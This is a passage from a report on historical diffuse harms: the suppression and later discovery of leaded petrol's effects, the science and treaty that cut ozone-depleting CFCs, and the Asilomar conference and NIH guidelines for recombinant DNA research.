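The committee admitted many of these limits. It wrote that it had studied few people for a short time, and that wider and longer use might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It urged the government not to let the investigation lapse and asked Congress to pay for further studies under the Surgeon General, but these never took place. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, wrote that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for any further research. Ethyl and scientists it employed carried out the studies that followed.

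Officials took the danger to workers more seriously. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* lists rules for the states to adopt. Factory workers would have their blood examined weekly at first, and anyone showing signs of absorbing lead would move to other work. Manufacturers would have to ventilate their plants, label containers as dangerous and dye the petrol to discourage people from cleaning with it. Further rules covered mixing, distribution, garages and filling stations. People who only breathed the exhaust got no comparable protection, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

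### How the damage stayed hidden

Once almost everyone was breathing lead, researchers had no unexposed people for comparison. Kehoe had reported a similar problem at the 1925 conference. He had found lead in the animals he was using as unexposed controls, and it had apparently escaped from his own experiments.

Kehoe went on to study lead for about forty years, mostly with industry money. He found it in everyone he tested and concluded that lead in the body was natural. He argued that the body gets rid of about as much lead as it takes in, that lead is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below it. To find the threshold, he had people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. From the results, he put the threshold for symptoms at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children. Such an experiment can show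 when adults start to feel ill, but it can't rule out damage that causes no symptoms, especially in children.

Few other people could have corrected him. According to Kovarik, one Public Health Service official called it extremely unusual for one small group to do all the research on a medical question. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the industry paid for most of the work and relied on the scientists it supported to explain the results.

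The effect was also too small to see in any one person. Suppose lead lowers every child's IQ by 5 points. A child who would have scored 100 scores 95, and neither parents nor doctors have any reason to suspect poisoning. But the share of children scoring below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%. Even that increase could go unnoticed if it were gradual and happened everywhere, because test publishers periodically reset the average score to 100.

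### Patterson, Needleman and the catalytic converter

The missing comparison came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was studying the age of the Earth, not health. He was measuring lead in meteorites to calculate that age, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. After developing much cleaner methods, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

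In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times as much lead as it would naturally. He called Kehoe's threshold an opinion without evidence. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, thought it so wrong that the journal should print it and let others refute it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, because members of the institute's board of visitors who worked for the oil industry put pressure on his dean. Polar ice later confirmed his findings. Layers that formed before the industrial revolution contained far less lead, and they provided the unexposed comparison that no living population could.

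Patterson had shown that modern exposure was abnormal, which strongly suggested but did not prove that it was doing harm. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues supplied more direct evidence by measuring lead in children's dentine, the hard tissue inside teeth, which preserves a record of past exposure. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* reports that, among children with no signs of lead poisoning, those with more lead did worse on IQ and language tests and behaved worse at school. In 1990 a combined analysis of twelve later studies supported the finding. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes Needleman's study as the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ. Regulators who wanted this kind of proof before acting would have had to wait until 1979, 56 years after sales began.

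By 1979, however, the United States was already removing lead from petrol, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers had begun fitting these to meet limits on the exhaust gases that cause smog, so new cars needed unleaded petrol whether or not lead harmed children. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds, when American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of it a year, and a court upheld the order in 1976. It's unclear how fast the health case alone would have succeeded, but the campaign against smog, which people could see and smell, helped.

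Leaded petrol had largely disappeared from the United States by 1986 and from most of Europe by 2000. A United Nations partnership that began in 2002 aimed to end its use worldwide by 2008, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after Midgley's team discovered the additive.

### Estimates of the damage

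McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead in childhood had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, 5.9 points each on average. The researchers reached the total in three steps:

1. They took blood measurements of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016, and worked out what share of children fell into each of seven ranges.
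2. Nobody had made such surveys before 1976. The researchers therefore used the relationship between blood lead and leaded petrol consumption from 1976 to 1993 to estimate children's blood lead from 1940 to 1975.
3. They multiplied the number of people in each range by the IQ loss that earlier studies had associated with that much lead, and added up the results.

The second step matters a lot because many of the worst-affected people were born before 1976. The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and other sources, although petrol was the main source for most of the period. Exposure later fell greatly. In the surveys, about 99% of children born in the late 1970s had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, compared with 1.4% of those born between 2011 and 2015.

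The third step, which has attracted the most criticism, relies on an analysis by Bruce Lanphear and colleagues that pooled seven studies of children. Ernhart, whose own data were in the pool, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that it had not adequately controlled for differences between families. If children with more lead also tend to have less educated parents or less stimulating homes, some of the IQ gap has nothing to do with lead. She also criticised the use of blood lead measured around the time of the IQ test, the measure with the strongest link to IQ. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had agreed in advance to use whichever measure predicted IQ best, and that other studies also favoured this one. Agreeing in advance limits the room for picking results afterwards, but it doesn't remove differences between families.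 Even if those differences explained half of the association, the loss would still be about 400 million IQ points.

The estimates for mental illness are less certain. McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025), in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population*, attribute 151 million extra mental disorders to lead by 2015. They state that this figure assumes the published links between lead and mental illness are causal. Popular Science's *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans’ mental health* points out that the figure was scaled up from small studies and not checked against national trends in mental health.

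*Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* followed 579 people whose blood lead had been measured at age 11. Each additional 5 µg/dL of lead was associated with a score 1.49 points higher on a scale of general mental illness with an average of 100. The confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 2.77 points, so the true link could be very weak or nearly twice as strong as estimated.

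The figure of 151 million is also easy to misread as the number of people made ill. It is a count of disorders, and one person can have several. McFarland and his colleagues estimate that lead raised the average tendency towards mental illness by 0.13 standard deviations. If half of all Americans would have had a disorder anyway, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 55%, or roughly 16 million more people.

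Lead harms adults too, for example by raising blood pressure, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of early deaths worldwide to leaded petrol. The exact totals are uncertain, but the exhaust almost certainly did far more damage than the factories.

### Blindness or suppression

Leaded petrol is clearly a missed harm, and a European collection of missed warnings includes it. Why people missed it is less clear. They may have missed it because people overlook slow, subtle dangers, or because companies knew about the danger and hid it.

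Plenty of evidence points to suppression. The companies paid for the government's first study and gained a veto over its results. Officials at the Bureau of Mines avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case the press saw them. Hayhurst secretly passed the critics' arguments to the government and wrote an unsigned editorial for the American Journal of Public Health about the fuel's "complete safety".

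Company representatives also claimed that only lead could prevent engine knock. Midgley told chemists in 1925 that lead was the only material available, although he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. Kettering was more careful at the Washington conference, where he said that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock but ordinary petrol did not. The companies may have believed that no alternative was as practical, since a blend needed 10 to 20% alcohol to match a few grams of lead. Benzene was also unsafe, because it causes leukaemia. Even so, telling the public that there were no alternatives was misleading.

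Failure to see the harm explains other parts of the story better. Most of the public health experts at the conference did not side with Henderson and Hamilton. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics gave no grounds for banning the fuel. That was true, but those statistics could not have revealed slow poisoning. Frederick Flinn, who studied the additive for Ethyl, admitted in a confidential letter that the more he worked with it, the more confused he was about whether it endangered the public. He was convinced there was some hazard but didn't know how large it was. If he had simply been covering up a known danger, he would have had little reason to express confusion in private.

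Some people saw the risk and accepted it. Hayhurst was not honest with the public about the danger, but he wrote privately that he could agree with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, though human progress could not continue under such restrictions. Many experts also believed that oil was running out and that leaded petrol would make it last longer.

The two main explanations support each other. Standard Oil could not hide the Bayway deaths for more than a few days once a medical examiner and dozens of reporters were involved. Information about the effects of exhaust was much easier to control, because it came only from expensive research, and the industry paid for most of it. Schubert expected people to sleepwalk into disasters that are hard to observe. His list of conditions leaves out the possibility that a company with a lot of money at stake will help keep the harm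 hard to observe, as happened here.

Henderson and Hamilton warned of the danger in time, and Clark did so before the fuel went on sale. They reasoned from what doctors already knew about lead's effects on printers, painters and miners, and did not need to know anything about IQ. They lacked proof, and the two sides disagreed about who had to provide it. Most of the experts wanted strong evidence of harm before a ban, while Henderson wanted manufacturers to show that a substance was harmless before they sold it. His rule would have stopped leaded petrol, but nobody can fully prove that a product is harmless, so it might also have stopped many useful ones. The continued independent research that the committee requested would have been a much less restrictive precaution, and might have exposed the problem decades earlier.

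Americans later forgot most of the argument. When companies went to court in 1974 to stop the government from restricting lead, no lawyer on either side knew about the controversy of the 1920s. Ten years later Chicago banned leaded petrol, and the New York Times called it the first ban of its kind, although the paper had reported New York's ban in 1924.

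## Ozone-depleting chemicals

Unlike the harm from leaded petrol, the harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was not missed, although it was also slow and invisible. CFCs are colourless gases that damage the ozone layer, a region 15 to 30 kilometres up that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. The extra radiation that gets through causes skin cancers that appear decades later and look like any others. Yet governments agreed to restrict CFCs before anyone could identify a single person they had harmed in this way.

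### A safe refrigerant

Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. All three are toxic, the first two can burn, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, whose team had discovered leaded petrol, helped develop a CFC later sold as Freon. At a chemists' meeting in 1930 he inhaled some and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

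He was right on both points. CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe in a kitchen. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, in foam and for cleaning electronics, and by the early 1970s they were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common types. Most of this eventually escaped into the air, where almost nothing removed it because the chemicals were so stable. CFCs had passed the obvious safety tests, so people had little reason to study their effects 30 kilometres up.

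The British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air over the Atlantic in 1971, using a very sensitive instrument he had invented. The concentration was less than one part per billion, and he wrote in 1973 that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

### How chlorine destroys ozone

The chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered where the gases ended up. In June 1974 he and Mario Molina, a junior colleague at the University of California, Irvine, published an answer in the journal Nature:

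1. CFCs don't dissolve in rain or react with other gases in the lower atmosphere, so they last for decades and spread around the world.
2. Some drift up into the stratosphere, where they meet strong ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. It breaks chlorine atoms off them.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
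5. The chlorine atom is free to start again. It stops only when it forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which eventually sinks and washes out in rain.

Steps 3 and 4 together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom unchanged. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules, so even such a small amount of gas could matter.

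Researchers could test the theory without waiting for the ozone to disappear. If it was right, CFCs would become scarcer with height as sunlight broke them up, and the stratosphere would contain chlorine monoxide. Measurements from balloon flights in 1975 and 1976 confirmed both predictions.

### Spray cans and the loss of urgency

Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use. Many consumers stopped buying them after the theory reached the newspapers, and some companies advertised that their products contained no CFCs. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays. Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them, while the European Community agreed only to cut their use by 30%.

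In the early 1980s the danger seemed to shrink. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at roughly their current rate:

| Year of report | Predicted loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mostly because chemists had measured the relevant reactions more accurately. An observer in 1984 could reasonably have suspected a false alarm. Many Americans also thought the ban on sprays had solved the problem. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes by then, and other uses were driving world production up again. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts.

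### The hole and the treaty

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported measurements from Halley, a research station in Antarctica. In the 1960s the station had measured about 300 Dobson units of ozone overhead each October, equivalent to a layer 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. By 1984 the October figure was below 200. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as possible errors. Once NASA scientists had checked the data, their maps showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

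Nobody had predicted this because the models dealt with reactions between gases, while the Antarctic losses depend on clouds. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, and the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, describe the process. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from stable compounds into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight arrives in spring.

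In 1986, chlorine from CFCs was only one of several explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists blamed the solar cycle, or a change in the winds that was bringing up air with little ozone. To test these explanations, American scientists flew a research aircraft into the polar vortex in August and September 1987. They found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply just where ozone fell, which the rival theories could not easily explain. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, the same day as one of the flights that showed this most clearly, and before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

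The original treaty required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine, because the gases last so long that keeping their concentrations steady required a cut of about 85%. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had more time, and from 1990 a fund helped cover their costs. Every country has now ratified the treaty, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

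### Why governments acted

The theory was enough for some countries to act. The United States banned CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone losses, relying on a chemical argument and the balloon measurements. But European governments read the same science and did much less, and American interest faded as scientists lowered their predictions of ozone loss.

It is harder to tell how much the hole contributed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators deliberately ignored it because nobody could yet explain it. He was in a good position to know, but the satellite maps were already famous when the main negotiations began in December 1986, and they probably influenced the politicians who instructed the delegates. The word "hole", a metaphor for a region with very little ozone, made a trace-gas measurement easy to picture and so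 made a diffuse harm salient.

There is better evidence that the hole affected the later cuts. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs were probably the main cause of the Antarctic losses and that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Skin cancer gave people a familiar reason to care about ozone loss. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, and the ridicule hurt his side of the argument. Cass Sunstein, in an article comparing the ozone and climate treaties, reports a government estimate that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimate depends on the value placed on each life and on forecasts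 for nearly two centuries, but even a hundredth of those benefits would exceed the cost. The United States stood to gain even if it acted alone, so it had less reason than usual to wait for other countries.

Spray can manufacturers could already replace CFCs with propane and butane or fit a hand pump. Propane and butane are flammable, so using them brought back a little of the danger that CFCs had removed. Replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators were still years away in 1987. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could probably produce them in about five years if regulation created a market. The treaty therefore helped to create these substitutes, but negotiators first needed to be confident that chemists could find them.

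Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. This made the treaty easier to negotiate and enforce. But leaded petrol had even fewer producers, and their small number helped the industry control the research. With CFCs, by contrast, governments paid for much of the important research, including Rowland and Molina's work and the Antarctic measurements. DuPont also expected to sell the replacements, whereas the Ethyl Corporation had little to offer in place of lead.

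No single factor explains the outcome, and nobody can test what would have happened without a particular factor because there is only one ozone layer. But governments adopted the first restrictions before scientists discovered the ozone hole, and agreed to the treaty before scientists had proven what caused it, so neither step required the later finding.

### The world avoided

The preparedness paradox leaves people arguing about what the year 2000 repairs prevented, but researchers understand ozone chemistry well enough to simulate what would have happened without regulation. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and other institutions did this in their 2009 paper *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* Their model linked the chemistry to temperature and winds, because losing ozone cools the stratosphere and changes its circulation,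 which in turn affects the chemistry. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year.

In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone over the poles was severely depleted all year. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the kind of reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica, and ozone in that layer collapsed within a few years. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer.

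Later studies extended the method:

- Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.
- Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that the Antarctic hole would already have been about 40% larger by 2013.
- Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that uncontrolled CFCs would have added about 2.5 °C to global warming by 2100. CFCs are themselves strong greenhouse gases, and the extra ultraviolet light would have damaged plants that absorb carbon dioxide.

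The results for distant years depend heavily on the assumed growth. At 3% a year, production rises about twelvefold between 1980 and 2065, but at 1% it only slightly more than doubles. The simulations also assume that nobody would have reacted, even when a few minutes of summer sunlight had become dangerous. That is an extreme case of the sleepwalking Schubert thinks people predict too often. Without the 1987 treaty, countries would very probably have signed a later one or passed their own bans. The 67% is therefore a forecast of what would happen if nobody reacted, and reading it as the effect of signing in 1987 overstates what the treaty achieved.

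The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that even the early cuts were mostly ones countries already had reason to make for themselves. They were disputing what the treaty achieved, not whether the danger was real. The chemistry makes ozone depletion one of the clearest examples of an averted harm, though people averted only part of it, since the hole still opens every year.

The ozone hole averaged 9.6 million square miles during the worst weeks of 2026. Newman told NOAA that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or 10 to 20%, if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their peak level of 2000. This is a more modest comparison of how much the reduction in chlorine has already helped, and it requires no assumptions about what industry would have done.

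### The state of the recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but these chemicals leave the atmosphere slowly. Since about 2000, their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen roughly a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared.

The 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next assessment may revise these dates. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists its executive summary as available and the full report as due at the end of the year. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s but gives no source for that date.

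The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals barely changed between the two years, but an unusually large polar vortex in 2026 created more of the cold air in which ozone loss occurs.

The treaty exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as *feedstocks*, or ingredients for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected only 0.5% of this material to escape and its use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's findings that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. Multiplying the increases in use and leakage rate gives emissions about 19 times what they would have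 been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% had escaped.

The study estimates that the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, most likely 7, to about 2073. That implies recovery by about 2066 without the leaks, much later than the UN's date of 2040 for the world outside the poles. The two must define recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date. This small, diffuse harm kept growing despite one of the best-known environmental successes because the exemption that allowed it looked harmless and attracted little attention.

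Some of the replacements created a new risk. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added them to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and that it should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that applies to most new technologies, now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

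CFCs are a better example than leaded petrol of a technology whose harm was unknown when it was introduced. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous before anyone added it to petrol, whereas in 1930 nobody knew that chlorine could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. A ban would have cost little then, but there was no good argument for one, and it would have left people with refrigerators that could kill them.

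CFCs turned out to be easier to control than established technologies usually are. Rowland and Molina showed the need for control before anyone had detected the damage. Some uses were also easier to change than others, so governments could start with deodorant and hairspray and leave refrigerators until later. Replacing CFCs also proved cheaper than the industry had warned.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions easy to correct, by moving in small steps and learning quickly from mistakes. The Montreal Protocol is unusually easy to correct. Its members receive a scientific assessment at least every four years and can tighten the limits on substances it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. The inadequate cuts agreed in 1987 therefore mattered less than they might have.

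Nobody can remove the CFCs already in the stratosphere. If the ozone layer over Antarctica recovers in 2066, that will be 92 years after Rowland and Molina's paper. The case escaped the dilemma in that industry could change in time to prevent most of the damage, but it had already released enough CFCs to keep the ozone hole opening for most of a century.

### Harms without a signal or a substitute

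Several things made this diffuse harm unusually easy to measure. The main CFCs have no significant natural source, so almost all of what is in the air was manufactured. The British had been measuring ozone at Halley since the 1950s for unrelated reasons, so a record existed from before the damage. Researchers studying lead had no such record until Patterson analyzed polar ice. Ozone is also a single quantity, and researchers can check measurements of it from different instruments against each other.

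Measurements can also reveal violations of the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were declaring almost no production. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

Tracking the ozone layer's recovery depends on somebody continuing to pay for the instruments. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on the arrangements.

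A harm with no agreed unit, no earlier record and many possible causes would be much harder to handle this way. If a technology gradually made people lonelier or worse at judging evidence, for example, researchers could run surveys but would struggle to separate its effect from those of other changes over the same years. They might never have evidence as conclusive as the Halley measurements.

A clear signal of harm isn't enough to bring quick action without an affordable substitute. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and the record is at least as good as the one for ozone. Emissions still rose for decades, because fossil fuels powered most of the economy and replacing them was expensive. Leaded petrol could have been replaced, since there were other ways to stop engine knock, but nobody was measuring what the exhaust did to children. CFCs had both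 a clear signal and affordable replacements. These cases suggest that the success with ozone is a poor guide to harms that have neither, though three cases can't prove that a diffuse harm needs both before governments will act quickly.

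## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA from different sources that scientists have joined together in a laboratory. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Nobody had detected any harm from the experiments, whereas the chemists who warned about CFCs could at least measure the gas in the air.

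According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the foreign DNA is normally one gene or less, alongside thousands of the bacterium's own. But some people worried that one gene might be enough to cause harm, for example if it produced a toxin or caused cancer.

### From a phone call to a conference

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, another biologist, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and phoned Berg to tell him how dangerous he thought it was. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a detailed case study, describes Berg's reaction as annoyance and disbelief. Berg then talked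 to colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

Few laboratories could have done such work at the time. At a meeting in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, which could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg.

The committee published a letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science.

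About 150 scientists from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. For three days they showed little sign of agreeing. On the last evening, lawyers explained what might happen to scientists and universities if an experiment injured someone. One of the four non-scientists taking part recalls, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), having to warn scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Berg told Grace that some of the scientists "blanched". The next day the scientists voted overwhelmingly to resume most experiments under restrictions. Fear, including fear of lawsuits, therefore influenced even this unusually deliberate procedure.

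### Matching precautions to risk

The scientists had almost no data on how likely any of the dangers were. Instead of estimating probabilities, they sorted experiments into rough classes and attached precautions to each. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg and four other organisers wrote, sets out the scheme:

| Class | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
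|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate risk | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
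| High risk | Experiments that might create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Postponed | Using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | None considered adequate |

*Physical containment*, such as cabinets and airlocks, keeps organisms in the laboratory. *Biological containment* uses weakened bacteria that are unlikely to survive if they get out. For example, scientists can remove a gene so that a bacterium depends on a nutrient that is rare outside the laboratory.

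The conference could only make recommendations. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the country's biological research, turned them into guidelines. NIH (1976) announced these on 23 June 1976 and made them binding on its own laboratories and everyone it funded. It named the four levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and the three of biological containment EK1 to EK3.

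A weakened strain qualified as EK2 if no more than about one in 100 million copies of the foreign DNA survived outside the laboratory. At that rate, if a worker accidentally swallowed 1,000 bacteria, almost certainly none would survive. But a litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so pouring it down a drain could leave 10,000 survivors. This is one reason the guidelines also required physical containment and limited experiments on harmful products to 10 litres.

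Each of the two kinds of containment was meant to work if the other failed. But the weakened bacteria were tougher than their designers had thought. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later repeated some of the early tests and found that the weakened strains could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers.

The scheme also depended on regular revision. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) states that precautions should start high and change only on substantial evidence, with a review at least once a year. This let scientists who disagreed about the danger accept the same rules, since those who thought the rules too strict could expect to get them relaxed. AI companies' capability thresholds, which tie precautions to what a model can do, work in a similar way.

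### How one experiment changed class

Berg's postponed experiment shows how the classes changed. The 1974 letter asked scientists not to put DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. The Asilomar statement allowed it at the moderate level, with weakened bacteria. The 1976 guidelines were stricter, requiring either P4 laboratories with EK2 bacteria or P3 laboratories with EK3 bacteria. Nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval by January 1977, so in practice scientists needed a P4 laboratory, and there were very few of those.

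In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. They agreed that it was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH scientists also tested the danger Pollack had described, using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Working in a P4 laboratory, they put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection. The mice did not catch the virus.

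In December 1978, NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some altogether. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, usually to relax them further. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) exempted most ordinary work with *E. coli* K-12, and by then an experiment that Berg had once given up as too dangerous no longer needed special permission.

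The evidence behind these revisions was thinner than their number suggests. NIH did not publish a plan for a full programme of risk experiments until April 1979, four months after the first major relaxation. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thought that the few experiments NIH paid for left some central questions open. Much of the reassurance came from thousands of laboratories doing the work without anybody getting ill.

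That argument failed badly for leaded petrol, which did its damage slowly. It works better for recombinant DNA because people mainly feared infections, which would probably have appeared within weeks. However, a bacterium that caused cancer might have gone unnoticed for decades.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Many people objected to scientists setting the rules for their own work. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council called for a halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents to study the question.

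The board included a nurse, a community worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. Talbot says none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

Many scientists had feared that public involvement would lead to a ban. In Cambridge, it led to roughly the rules the scientists had written, after a delay of about six months. The outcome might differ elsewhere, and the city's review board started from guidelines that experts had already prepared. But the case suggests that people with no stake in the research can assess it sensibly if they have enough time and information.

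In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the guidelines to private companies. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway, partly because they worried about being sued.

### Prudence or over-reaction

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. If 100 million experiments had each carried a one-in-ten-million chance of a noticeable outbreak, there would have been about ten outbreaks, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 20,000. The average experiment was therefore extremely safe, but this doesn't show that every kind was, since scientists did the most worrying ones rarely and under strict containment, or not at all. Church mentions a mousepox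 virus that became more harmful when researchers altered it, although they had expected it to become less so.

In this report's terms, the main danger discussed at Asilomar was a false alarm. Berg accepts that he and his colleagues overestimated the risk, but thinks caution was sensible when they had no data. He told Grace that most members of his committee had privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but none of them could say the risk was zero. If so, they weren't predicting a disaster, and the lack of one doesn't prove them wrong.

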